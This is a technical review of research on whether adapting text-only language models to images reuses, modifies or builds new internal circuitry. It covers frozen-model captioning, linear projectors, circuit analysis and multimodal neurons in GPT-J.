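# Whether vision-language adaptation builds new circuitry inside the language model

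## How a language model is given images, and what would count as new circuitry

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that accepts images as well as text. A user can give it a photograph of a horse, ask what animal the picture shows, and get a written answer. Developers build most VLMs from a finished text-only model, called the base language model. They attach a separately trained image encoder and train a small connector between the two. Often they then train the language model further on images and text. The base language model's original training data contained many sentences about horses but no pictures of them.

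When a VLM answers a question about an image, its language model may process the image using circuitry learned from text, circuitry that visual training has modified, or new circuitry that does something the base model could not. How much of the existing research on the internals of text-only models applies to a VLM depends on which of these is true.

### From photograph to answer

The image encoder divides the photograph into small square patches and computes a vector, a list of numbers, for each. In the VLM that Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, examined, one picture becomes 575 such vectors. A language model cannot take them as they are, since its inputs must have the length of its own word vectors and lie somewhere its layers can use. The connector, or projector, makes the conversion. In LLaVA, the model that Liu, Li and colleagues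 (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, introduced, the projector is one matrix:

$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v, \qquad Z_v = g(X_v)$$

Here $X_v$ is the image, $g$ the encoder, $Z_v$ the patch vectors and $W$ the trained matrix. Each vector in $H_v$ is an image token and has the same length as the vector for a word. Other VLMs use a network of two or three layers instead of $W$.

The language model looks up a vector for each token of the question, a token being a word or a piece of one. The image tokens go beside these in a single sequence, as Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, set out. For $m$ patches and $n$ text tokens it is

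$$\big(P(v_1), \dots, P(v_m),\; e_1, \dots, e_n\big)$$

where $P$ is the projector, $v_i$ the encoder's vector for patch $i$, $P(v_i)$ the resulting image token and $e_j$ the vector for text token $j$. From here on the language model runs as it would on text. Its layers update the vector at every position, and a last matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for each token in the vocabulary. If all goes well, "horse" scores highest. Information flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so when the picture stands before the question, nothing computed at the image positions can depend on what the user asked.

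Training compares those scores with a caption that somebody wrote for the picture. For caption tokens $y_t$ the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x_{\text{img}})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$, including any instruction. The sum runs over the caption alone, so the loss contains no term for predicting the image. A projector therefore succeeds to the extent that its output makes the language model produce the right words, which favours vectors that existing machinery can already use.

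The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a VLM that adds features from three levels of the encoder to the hidden states of the first three language-model layers. In such a model, the hidden state at an image position in the third layer includes newly added encoder output, so a researcher who attributes all of it to the language model will overstate what the language model did.

### Three training recipes

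Projector-only training keeps the weights of the encoder and the language model fixed and trains only the projector, which can be as simple as one linear layer. Krojer and colleagues built nine VLMs this way, from three language models and three encoders. An automated judge gave their captions an average of 6.0 out of 10, against 8.5 for a fully trained VLM of similar size. *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues, 2021) describes an early related system, Frozen, which trained an image encoder from scratch while keeping a language model of 7 billion parameters fixed. Error signals passed back through the language model's layers to reach the encoder. Training of this kind cannot build new structure inside the language model, so anything new must be in the projector or the encoder.

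For LLaVA, Liu and colleagues first trained $W$ alone on 595,000 image-caption pairs, then trained $W$ and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers about images. They kept the encoder frozen throughout. Qwen3-VL's training follows the same order, with 67 billion tokens for the projector, about a trillion with every weight free to change, and then two more stages on longer inputs. Once the language model's weights can change, training might reuse existing circuitry, alter it or build new circuitry. Researchers can still compare the result with the base model, and can use a checkpoint saved between the stages to see what the base model's unaltered weights do with images. But Qwen3-VL is trained on so much more data that a finding about LLaVA may not hold for it.

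Joint pretraining mixes images and text while the language model is still acquiring its basic abilities. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, call training early fusion when it includes images from the first step, and late fusion when images are added after text-only pretraining. Late fusion is still the prevailing method, according to *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), though the field has been moving toward early fusion. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) describes the purest version, which has no separate encoder and does not start from a text-only model. Researchers can still study whether such a model processes images and text with the same parts, but not what visual training added, because there is no earlier text-only version to compare it with.

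A model labeled "native multimodal" may still have started from a trained text-only model. *InternVL3* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the label for a model whose language component started from finished text-only weights, to save computation, and then went through about 200 billion tokens of mixed training. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) uses it for a model trained on roughly 15 trillion mixed tokens on top of Kimi K2, which had already been trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. Both models can be compared with their text-only starting points, but 15 trillion more tokens would change any model, whatever they contained. To attribute a change to vision, one would want a copy of the base model trained for equally long on text alone.

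Performance results are mixed on how much text training contributes. Liew and colleagues switched small models, mostly of 300 million parameters, from text to image-caption data at different points in training. In their fitted law, a token of plain text lowers the loss on captions about 0.013 times as much as a caption token does. This would suggest that text pretraining contributes almost nothing to captioning, but the captions were short web labels, which a model can predict badly for reasons unrelated to recognising the object. On questions about images, Tsimpoukelli and colleagues got 29.5% right with the frozen language model and 0.0% with a system trained from scratch on captions. This suggests that text training does help, but a version trained with every image blacked out got 26.2%, so most of that score could be reached without seeing the images. Neither comparison shows which parts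 of the network were responsible for the results.

### Tools for looking inside

Consider one image token, from a patch on the horse's neck. The vector at its position starts as the projector's output, and every layer adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream, and each position in the sequence has its own. Two kinds of component write to it. An attention head copies information between positions, for instance from the neck patch to the end of the question, where the answer will appear. It computes

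$$\mathrm{Softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}} + M\right)V$$

where the queries $Q$ and keys $K$ determine how much each position draws on each other one, the values $V$ carry what the head copies, $d_h$ is the size of the head's vectors and the mask $M$ blocks later positions. An MLP neuron works at a single position. It fires when the residual stream matches a certain pattern and then adds a fixed vector. A neuron that fires on horse-like states might add a vector that raises the scores of "horse" and "pony".

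A circuit is the set of heads and neurons that together carry out a task, in this case getting from the picture to the word "horse". To check a proposed circuit, researchers disable everything else and measure how much of the performance remains. The circuit's faithfulness is the ratio $F(C)/F(M)$, where $F(C)$ is the score of the circuit alone and $F(M)$ is the score of the whole model.

Other tools deal with what the hidden states contain. A feature is a direction in the residual stream that stands for a recognisable concept, such as "horse" or "to the left of". Features far outnumber the dimensions available, so they overlap, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to pull them apart. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each hidden state $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

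$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $f(x)$ lists how strongly each feature is present, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. A penalty during training keeps most entries of $f(x)$ at zero. The logit lens, a cruder method that needs no training, applies the model's final word-scoring matrix to a hidden state from an earlier layer. If "horse" ranks near the top at the neck patch halfway through the network, the state there already points toward that word.

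Researchers can show that the model uses what they have found only by intervening on it. Ablation removes a component or a direction, often by substituting its average output, to see what the model can no longer do. Patching copies an internal state from one run into another. A researcher might run the model on a photograph of a cow, save the output of one head, and insert it while the model processes a photograph of a horse. If the answer changes to "cow", that head carries the animal's identity. Patching also works between two models with the same architecture, such as a VLM and its base model.

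Model diffing compares a model's internals before and after training. Naghashyar and colleagues take an SAE fitted to the base model, continue fitting it on the VLM, and compute the cosine between each feature's old and new directions. A value near 1 means the direction has barely changed.

### Telling the three answers apart

All three definitions concern a function, meaning a job that some part of the network does for particular inputs. One function is raising the score of "horse" when the residual stream represents a horse. Another is working out from raw patch vectors that several patches belong to the same animal. A VLM could perform one of these functions with old parts and the other with new ones.

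*Reuse* means that the part does its job with the base model's weights, so restoring those weights leaves the function intact. *Modification* means that the base model has some version of the function, and visual training changed its strength, the inputs that trigger it or its connections to other parts. Restoring the original weights weakens or redirects it. *Construction* means that the function is absent from the base model on every input and depends on weights that training changed. The first condition excludes text mechanisms that training only strengthened, and the second excludes dormant abilities that only needed an unusual input to bring them out.

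The phrase "on any input" matters because a model can seem to lack a function when it is tested in only one format. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) examined text-only models that abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one. In a chat layout, four of the six base models rarely answered correctly, so they had few correct answers to abandon, and the habit looked like a product of later training. In plain text, the base models often abandoned correct answers after a hint. The corresponding check for a VLM is to feed image tokens to the base language model. If the function appears there, training did not build it. Its absence would be weaker evidence that training did, because the VLM's final projector had adapted to a changed language model. Training a projector specifically for the base model makes the test fairer.

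Whether something counts as new also depends on the level of description. Suppose training connects two old heads so that together they do something the base model could not. Each head has been reused or modified, but the circuit they form has been constructed. Anyone claiming that training built something should therefore specify whether they mean a head, a neuron or a whole circuit.

A frozen language model cannot satisfy the second requirement, because none of its weights change. It may still compute things that it never computed on text. The model inside Frozen has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so text can place only 32,000 different vectors at any input position, while a projector can place any vector there. Heads and neurons respond to any input, including combinations that no sentence produces. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues compare their method to prefix tuning, which trains input vectors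 to produce a wanted behaviour from a fixed network. Under the definitions above, this counts as reuse of the weights, but freezing them does not show whether the same part was ever used in the same way when the model processed text.

Testing whether visual training built a circuit requires comparing the VLM with its base model, because the overlap between image and text circuits in the finished model doesn't show what training changed. Suppose researchers find that one set of heads identifies the horse in a photograph and a largely different set identifies it from a written description. The photograph heads may have existed in the base model, doing the same job for some other kind of text. A VLM whose language model was frozen during training could show the same separation. Two tasks can also share every head even though training altered the weights inside all of them.

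| Test | Procedure | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | Train only the projector, then test the VLM on visual tasks | The base weights are enough for the tasks it passes | Whether text uses the same parts in the same way; how a fully trained VLM does the task |
| Circuit overlap | Find the circuits for one task posed as an image and as text, and count shared parts | Whether both kinds of input use the same parts now | Where any of the parts came from |
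| Swapping parts | Copy weights or internal states between the base model and the VLM | Whether a change in behaviour lies in the copied weights or states | Where the change lies if the swap does nothing |
| Diffing against the base model | Compare features or weights before and after visual training | What changed, and by how much | Whether the change affects behaviour; whether images caused it, unless there is a text-only control |
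| Ablation at two stages | Disable the same part before and after training, and compare the damage | Whether the part's role appeared, grew or shrank | That the role was absent from the base model on inputs nobody tried |

A persuasive case that adaptation built new circuitry would combine several kinds of evidence. Diffing or ablation would identify a candidate circuit, swapping weights between the base and adapted models would show that the circuit depends on changed weights, and a wide search of the base model, with image tokens among the inputs, would fail to find the same function.

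### What text-only fine-tuning suggests

Research on text-only models gives a reason to expect that adaptation builds little new circuitry. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studied entity tracking: after several sentences like "The apple is in Box F", the model has to complete "Box F contains the". In the base model, Llama-7B, the researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads that matched the full model's 66% accuracy on its own. They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned descendants, replacing every other head's output with its average. The circuit recovered 97% of the full model's accuracy in a model tuned on conversations, and 89% and 88% in two tuned on arithmetic, while random sets of heads recovered almost none. Arithmetic training had raised accuracy on the box task to 82%. When the researchers patched the outputs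 of the heads that fetch the answer from a tuned model into the base model, the base model's accuracy rose to the tuned model's level. The circuit had also grown: a fresh search in the arithmetic models found circuits of 175 heads, roughly containing the original 72, but the added heads did the same jobs as the old ones. This report counts such changes as modification. The study searched only among attention heads and left all MLP layers running, so it gives no evidence about new neurons.

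Later work on other behaviours largely agrees. Gupta and colleagues took the heads that respond to hints in the fine-tuned model and replaced their query and output weights with the base model's. The fine-tuned model's behaviour barely changed. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that a base model and its instruction-tuned version share seven of their ten strongest early heads and nine of their ten strongest late ones. Tuning more than doubled the average effect of the early group. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about training models to trust the prompt over memorised facts, but it started from an instruction-tuned model, so the machinery may have formed after the original pretraining.

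The exceptions come from tasks the starting model is poorly suited to. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose arithmetic problems that the base models did poorly on. The circuits kept mostly the same components, but the connections between them changed two to three times as much as the components did, and the researchers describe the result as new circuits. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) also reports that circuits moved substantially during fine-tuning, more in attention than in MLP layers. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers a more drastic conversion, in which models trained to predict the next word learn to fill in gaps anywhere in a text. The converted models kept their inherited circuits where left-to-right processing suited the task and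 recruited components in early layers where it did not.

Images could fall on either side of this divide. Text training never required the model to interpret patch vectors, so that task is closer to Wang's arithmetic than to Prakash's boxes. But the base model is already good at producing the word "horse" once the residual stream represents a horse. If the text-only pattern holds for images, new structure is more likely in the early layers, at the image positions, than in the later layers that choose the word.

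## Captioning images through a frozen language model and one linear layer

One way to find out what text training left behind for images to use is to fix the language model's weights and see how well it describes pictures anyway. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues did this in 2021 with Frozen, whose image encoder they trained from scratch through the fixed language model. The encoder turned each photograph into just two vectors, and trained on about three million captioned web images. With $\phi$ for the encoder's weights and $i_1, i_2$ for the two vectors, the gradient that trained the encoder is

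$$\nabla_\phi \mathcal{L} = \sum_{k=1}^{2} \left(\frac{\partial i_k}{\partial \phi}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial i_k}$$

The second factor depends on the language model's weights, so training fitted the encoder to this particular language model.

Frozen could also use facts that the language model had learned from text. In a hand-picked example, it named the Wright brothers when asked who invented the airplane in a picture, even though the caption dataset had general words such as "person" in place of proper names. On a benchmark of questions that need outside knowledge, Frozen got 5.9% right, compared with 4.0% when it used a 400-million-parameter language model and 3.3% for a version trained on blacked-out images.

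These results leave open whether the encoder did all the adapting. It had no earlier training on images and was trained entirely through the language model, so it could have learned to recognise airplanes and output a vector that works like the word "airplane". The language model would then have received something close to text, and its success would be little evidence that it can use the output of a network trained only on vision.

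### Freezing the encoder as well

In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) connected a pretrained image encoder to GPT-J, a text-only language model with 6 billion parameters. Their method, LiMBeR, freezes both networks and trains one linear layer between them on image captions. The encoder BEIT produces 196 patch vectors of 1,024 numbers each, and GPT-J's input vectors have 4,096 numbers. The layer therefore has 1,024 × 4,096 weights, or about 4.2 million, about 0.07% as many as GPT-J has.

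The researchers chose three encoders with increasing exposure to language. BEIT learned from images alone by predicting the contents of hidden patches. NF-ResNet learned to sort images into categories from a dictionary-like hierarchy of words. CLIP learned to match images with full captions. For comparison, the researchers also trained linear layers on encoders with random weights and their own copy of MAGMA, an earlier system that tunes the CLIP encoder and small adapter modules inside GPT-J.

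| Encoder attached to GPT-J | COCO captions | NoCaps captions | Questions, no examples | Questions, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (blind) | – | – | 20.6% | 37.0% |
| NF-ResNet, random weights | 4.8 | 5.0 | 25.3% | 37.4% |
| BEIT | 22.3 | 18.9 | 24.9% | 31.7% |
| NF-ResNet | 36.2 | 28.5 | 27.6% | 39.2% |
| BEIT, further trained on image categories | 51.0 | 45.3 | – | – |
| CLIP | 54.9 | 43.9 | 33.3% | 40.3% |
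| MAGMA, retrained (encoder and adapters tuned) | 47.5 | 38.7 | 24.6% | 41.5% |

The caption scores are CIDEr-D, which measures overlap with human captions and gives more weight to informative words. With CLIP, the linear layer beat the retrained MAGMA on both caption sets, so changing GPT-J did not visibly help there. On questions with four worked examples in the prompt, MAGMA scored slightly higher, and its original developers had reported a higher 43.8%. All of these scores are far below those of current models, but comparisons between rows are still useful.

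The captions are better evidence than the question-answering results. With no examples, attaching a random encoder raised question-answering accuracy from 20.6% to 25.3%, probably because the trained layer worked as a general prompt for answering questions. CLIP beat the random encoder by 8 points with no examples and by 3 points with four. On captions, the random encoders scored about 5 and CLIP about 50.

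BEIT was trained without language, but it evidently gave GPT-J information about what an animal looked like, though not enough detail to tell a squirrel from a rabbit. Merullo and colleagues captioned photographs of 50 kinds of animal and checked whether each caption named the right one. CLIP's captions were right 59% of the time, NF-ResNet's 43%, BEIT's 13% and the random encoder's 0.4%. But when BEIT's captions named the wrong animal, it was usually a similar one. On a measure of how close two words are in a taxonomy, BEIT's wrong animals averaged 0.80, the same as CLIP's. They also shared as many properties, such as stripes or claws, with the right animal as CLIP's did.

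The missing detail seems to come from the encoder. Simple classifiers trained directly on BEIT's output also had trouble with fine categories, and further training BEIT on labelled images more than doubled its caption scores with the architecture unchanged. The comparison between encoders is not fully controlled, since NF-ResNet supplied 2 image tokens, CLIP 144 and BEIT 196. GPT-J can also add details based on the text it has already written, such as a sandcastle after "the beach", without having detected them in the image.

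### Whether a linear map means that nothing new is needed

Merullo and colleagues conclude that vision models and language models organise concepts in similar ways. One could further infer that a language model needs nothing new to handle images. For captioning, LiMBeR supports this inference with respect to the language model's weights, which never changed. It provides stronger support than Frozen because a linear layer applied to one patch at a time cannot combine patches or compute nonlinear functions. Any such processing must happen in the encoder or in GPT-J, where later researchers found neurons that respond to pictured objects.

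The claim about similar organisation is harder to establish. A matrix with 1,024 inputs can map 1,024 independent directions to any targets. If an encoder had a separate direction for each animal, training could pair each one with the right word even if the two networks arranged animals very differently. A rotation is a stricter test because it preserves all distances and angles. In *SAVERA*, Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026) used a rotation to connect DINOv2, an encoder trained without language, to the language model Vicuna-7B, with both frozen. The rotation scored 0.35 on COCO captions (CIDEr, without the usual factor of 100), against 0.29 for a trained linear layer. This suggests that the two networks share some structure. Since a rotation is itself a linear map, the trained layer's lower score probably reflects how well training went.

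A two-layer network reached 0.47 in the same test, and the researchers' more elaborate connector reached 0.56. So when the encoder has had no language supervision, a linear layer loses a lot of usable information. The better connectors add new components, but these are outside the language model.

How much the connector has to learn also depends on whether it is later tuned jointly with the language model. Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs*, computed a projector from summary statistics of image vectors and word vectors, without captions. After the usual joint tuning of projector and language model, their VLMs scored between 96% and 106% of the scores of VLMs with a caption-trained projector. The projector evidently does not need to match pictures to words in detail if joint tuning follows. LiMBeR has no joint tuning, so its linear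 layer has to learn those matches itself.

Captioning is also an easy task. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) kept the language model frozen but used much larger models and harder questions. They trained a projector with 50 million parameters between a frozen encoder and GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion parameters. On MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions with images, the system got 56.8% right, against 42.3% without the images. In a separate series with the same encoder and training method, accuracy rose from 31.9% with a language model of 4 billion parameters to 45.3% with one of 14 billion, then levelled off. Accuracy without images stayed flat across those sizes, so the larger frozen models were getting more from the images.

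Recognition may still happen before the language model. In the GLM-5.2 system, a linear classifier on the projector's output separated object patches from background with a score of 0.96, where chance is 0.5. The language model's 78 layers added at most 0.03 to that score. Lee and colleagues took their encoder from an existing VLM, so language had probably already shaped it.

The same system failed at comparing several images. Across eight such tasks, it got 39.6% right with the images and 37.8% without, and almost half of its responses contained no usable answer. The projector had trained only on single images, which could explain the failure even if the language model had learned the necessary machinery from text. The researchers then trained the projector further on 1,000 examples of one task, finding the same point in two pictures, with both pictures combined into one image. Accuracy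 on that task rose from 26.2% to 56.4% with the language model still frozen. Training on a related task, matching parts that serve the same function, produced no gain on held-out examples. A frozen model's failure on a task is therefore weak evidence that it needs new circuitry until someone has trained the projector for that task.

### Where specialised visual skills are acquired

In *Cross-Modal Projection in Multimodal LLMs Doesn't Really Project Visual Attributes*, Verma, Choi and colleagues (2024) asked which part of a VLM is responsible when it learns to classify unfamiliar kinds of images. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on four datasets: 17 leaf diseases, 47 textures, 23 skin diseases and 4 categories of images from humanitarian crises. For each dataset, they tuned either the projector alone (about 20 million weights) or the projector and the language model together (about 7 billion).

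They also measured how much information the projected image vectors contained about the categories by training a separate small classifier, or probe, for each version of the model. All scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 1.

| Images | VLM: original | VLM: projector tuned | VLM: both tuned | Probe: original | Probe: projector tuned | Probe: both tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf diseases | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
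| Textures | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Skin diseases | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Humanitarian | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Tuning the projector improved the VLM on every task but made the probe perform worse. Verma and colleagues infer that the language model identifies the specialised attributes, even when its weights are frozen, and that the projector only helps it do so.

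Another possible explanation is that tuning the projector moved information about leaf diseases to where the language model could use it and discarded other details. The original vectors already contained much of this information, since the probe scored 0.57, but the VLM made little use of it. When only the projector changes, the improvement has to come from the projector's new weights, even if the language model's old weights turn the projector's output into a label.

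The probe also misses some of the information in the vectors. After joint tuning, the VLM scored 0.49 on skin diseases and the probe scored 0.25, although the language model receives the picture only as the vectors that the probe was given. A fall in the probe's score is therefore weak evidence that the vectors became less informative.

LLaVA's developers had already tuned its language model on images, so "frozen" here means fixed at weights that visual training had changed. This further complicates the question of new circuitry. The much larger gains from joint tuning suggest that changes inside the language model help with specialised categories. *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling* (2025) provides similar evidence. It reports that LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to fixed weights, worked as well on the language model alone as on the language model and encoder together. Neither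 result shows whether tuning created a new function or strengthened an existing one.

### Frozen and tuned language models compared

If adaptation builds something useful in the language model, VLMs with a tuned language model should outperform those with a frozen one. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) built a VLM with a frozen language model to study its internal features, and listed its scores beside those of LLaVA-1.5. The benchmarks include GQA, which has questions about objects and their relations in photographs, and POPE, which has questions about whether a given object is present.

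| | Frozen CLIP–Gemma | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Gemma-2, 2 billion parameters, frozen | Vicuna-1.5, 7 billion parameters, tuned |
| Projector | One linear layer | Two-layer network |
| Image tokens | 256 | 576 |
| Caption pairs in the first stage | 595,000 | 558,000 |
| GQA | 39.6% | 62.0% |
| POPE | 72.6% | 87% |

The gaps of 22 and 14 points cannot be attributed to tuning alone, because every other row differs too. The first LLaVA also has a tuned language model of 7 billion parameters, yet it scored 69.2% on POPE, below the frozen model and 18 points below the later LLaVA.

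A fair test would change only whether the language model is frozen. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues ran nearly this test in 2021, comparing Frozen, which keeps its language model fixed, with a version that tunes it at a lower learning rate. On questions about images, Frozen got 29.5% right and the tuned version got 24.0%. With four examples, Frozen got 38.2% and the tuned version got 29.2%. The researchers' explanation is that three million captions are too few to retrain a large language model without damaging its general abilities.

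More recent comparisons disagree on whether training the language model helps. *SAILViT* (2025) reports better results from training the language model when the image encoder is also trained. *Omni-Embed-Mini* (2026) covers models that produce vectors for search instead of answers. It reports that adding LoRA to the language model improved results on images, audio and other media in a 0.9-billion-parameter system but worsened them in a 2.3-billion-parameter one. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), which covers the same kind of model, states that freezing a text-only model seems to limit its understanding of other inputs.

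The closest match to the fair test uses 3D scans of objects instead of photographs. In *Projector Is All You Train*, Iskandar, Selvan and Victoroff (2026) attached one frozen 3D encoder to three language models. For each model, they trained either the projector alone or the projector with LoRA, using the same data in the same order and 16 hours on one GPU. They then retested the jointly trained systems with LoRA removed, which restores the original language model but keeps the new projector. The table gives the percentage of objects identified correctly in two collections, averaged over two ways of asking.

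| Language model | ModelNet40: frozen | ModelNet40: LoRA | ModelNet40: LoRA removed | Objaverse: frozen | Objaverse: LoRA | Objaverse: LoRA removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.8 | 53.5 | 38.1 | 64.0 | 63.2 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 59.6 | 58.9 | 54.1 | 60.9 | 69.9 | 58.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.0 | 55.7 | 52.1 | 70.9 | 70.7 | 53.0 |

The frozen versions did as well or better in five of the six comparisons. They had an advantage, since training only the projector is about twice as fast and they saw roughly twice as many examples. At equal numbers of examples, the frozen versions did better on ModelNet40 and the tuned ones on Objaverse. Only Llama started as a text-only model; the Qwen models already accepted images. But Llama's LoRA training used a learning rate ten times higher than Qwen's and ruined its ability to write coherent text, so the only comparison that starts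 from a text-only model is between a frozen version and a tuned version damaged by its training.

Removing LoRA lowered every score, by up to 18 points, and all the jointly trained systems then scored below their frozen counterparts. These systems had therefore come to rely on changed weights in the language model for a task that unchanged weights could handle about as well. But the projector had trained alongside the changed language model and may have fit the original one poorly, so the drop doesn't show that LoRA had built a new function.

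## Neurons in a text-only model that turn image input into words

GPT-J can caption a photograph of a horse when a single linear layer connects it to the image encoder BEIT. BEIT never saw text, so either the linear layer or GPT-J must turn its patch vectors into the word "horse". In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) examined individual neurons in this system, which came from Merullo and colleagues, and concluded that individual MLP neurons inside GPT-J do the conversion.

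### Scoring and decoding a neuron

In each prompt, the words "A picture of" follow the image tokens. GPT-J then generates a caption, choosing the highest-scoring token at each step. The researchers take the first noun of the caption, such as "horse" in "a horse and rider", because few earlier caption words could have influenced it. They then estimate how much each neuron contributed to that noun's score.

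An MLP layer in GPT-J computes

$$m = W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_{\text{in}}\,h)$$

where $h$ is the hidden state at one position. A row of $W_{\text{in}}$ holds the pattern that one of the layer's 16,384 neurons responds to, and $W_{\text{out}}$ holds the vector it adds. The function GELU passes large positive inputs almost unchanged and reduces strongly negative ones to nearly zero. For neuron $k$ and caption word $c$, the attribution score at patch $p$ is

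$$g_{k,c} = Z_p^k \,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial Z_p^k}$$

Here $Z_p^k$ is the neuron's value just before GELU, and $y_c$ is the word's logit, its score before conversion to a probability. The derivative is the rate at which the logit changes with the neuron's value. Multiplying the derivative by the value gives a rough estimate of how far the logit would fall if the value dropped to zero, which would switch the neuron off. One backward pass computes the derivative for every neuron.

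Individual scores are small, so many neurons must contribute to each word. The highest score in the researchers' published examples is 0.0214, which means switching off that neuron would lower the odds of the caption word by about 2%.

The researchers apply the logit lens to a neuron's output vector to find out what the neuron contributes. For neuron 2019 in layer 14, the top words include "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden". When the photograph contains a horse, this neuron fires at the patches that show it and adds a vector there that favours horse words. Later attention heads still have to carry that information to the end of the sequence. The logit lens does not account for this transfer and treats the vector as if it arrived unchanged.

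Under the logit lens, half of the high-scoring neurons are interpretable, which the researchers define as having at least seven English dictionary words of three or more letters among their top ten tokens. Some of the others also seem to matter for many pictures. Unit 15864 in layer 9 decodes to tokens such as "lihood" and "Advertisements", but it ranks among the top twenty neurons for five of the seven example images.

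### Where image content becomes readable

If the linear layer already translated patches into words, its output vectors should lie near the vectors of suitable words. Schwettmann and colleagues tested this on 1,000 photographs by looking up the five tokens closest to each image token. For one patch of a snowboarding picture, these were "heels", "merits", "flames", "platform" and "fledged". The researchers rated how well the words matched the pictures with CLIPScore, which compares the vectors that CLIP assigns to a text and an image. The image tokens averaged 19.17, about the same as random vectors (19.22), while GPT-J's captions averaged 23.62.

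The neurons did better. For each image, the researchers decoded the 100 highest-scoring neurons and kept the interpretable ones. The decoded words reached a CLIPScore of 23.43, against 21.74 when images were paired with neurons from other images. The score of 23.43 is close to that of GPT-J's full captions, but it comes from the best-matching neuron for each image, whereas GPT-J wrote only one caption. The 1.7-point gap over the shuffled pairs is therefore better evidence. On BERTScore, which compares the words with human captions, the neurons scored 0.385 and the shuffled pairs 0.363.

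Most of the top neurons lie between layers 5 and 10 of GPT-J's 28, which suggests that much of the translation happens fairly early. The horse neuron in layer 14 is later than most.

The nearest-word test doesn't show that the projected vectors lack meaning. Shukor and Cord (2024), in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, found that image tokens and text tokens occupy separate narrow regions inside frozen language models. If all image tokens point in roughly the same direction, their nearest words may reflect that shared direction more than the content of any patch. The snowboarding example fits this explanation, since the string "+++" is among the nearest tokens for 6 of the 35 patches listed. Later studies found readable content in projected inputs by decoding them in other ways.

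### What the neurons respond to

A neuron could raise the score of "horse" whatever the picture shows. To test for this, Schwettmann and colleagues arranged each neuron's activations on the 14 × 14 grid of patches, enlarged the grid to the size of the image and kept the most active 5% as a mask. They compared the mask with outlines that people had drawn around objects. In all 12 object categories tested, the top neurons' masks matched the outlines better than masks from random neurons in the same layers.

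Agreement is the area the mask and outline share divided by the total area they cover. In an example image where the horse neuron ranked among the top neurons, its mask alone scored 0.36, while the averaged mask of all the top neurons scored 0.68. A mask limited to 5% of the image can't fully cover a large object, so low scores are sometimes unavoidable.

A second test used ten categories from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. For each category, the researchers chose the 20 interpretable neurons that most often scored highly on training images, then measured their activity on new images. Each set of neurons was most active on images from its own category.

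Single neurons are less precise than the name "horse neuron" suggests. For one example image, the top twenty include neurons that decode to birds, aircraft, boats, insects, whales and satellites. For another, most of the top neurons decode to vehicles and traffic, but the fifth-ranked neuron decodes to "herd", "racing" and "horses". The caption word seems to come from the combined contributions of many loosely related neurons.

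### Removing the neurons

The researchers then ablated neurons in order of attribution score. Ablating 6,400 of them, about 1.4% of GPT-J's 458,752 MLP neurons (28 × 16,384), reduced the probability of the original caption word by 80% on average. Ablating 6,400 random neurons from the same layers barely changed it.

Captions often changed much sooner. In an example from the *Supplemental Material for Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, GPT-J first wrote "a man and his horse". Removing the top 50 neurons did not change this caption, but removing 100 changed it to "the soldiers on the road". Removing 6,400 random neurons left the original caption unchanged. In another example, "a dog with a cat" became "a lion and a zebra" after 100 removals and "a tiger" after 3,200. GPT-J kept writing grammatical English, so the ablation damaged its link to the picture more than its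 ability to write.

This is good evidence that the neurons matter for captions, but weaker evidence that each one represents a particular object. The researchers ranked neurons by their estimated effect on a word and then measured that same word's probability, so random neurons are a weak baseline. Neurons that are equally active on the picture but have low attribution scores would be a stronger one. In the horse example, the researchers ranked neurons by their effect on "man", the first noun, but removing them also made the horse disappear from the caption. Either those neurons also made "horse" more likely, or the new opening led GPT-J to a different continuation.

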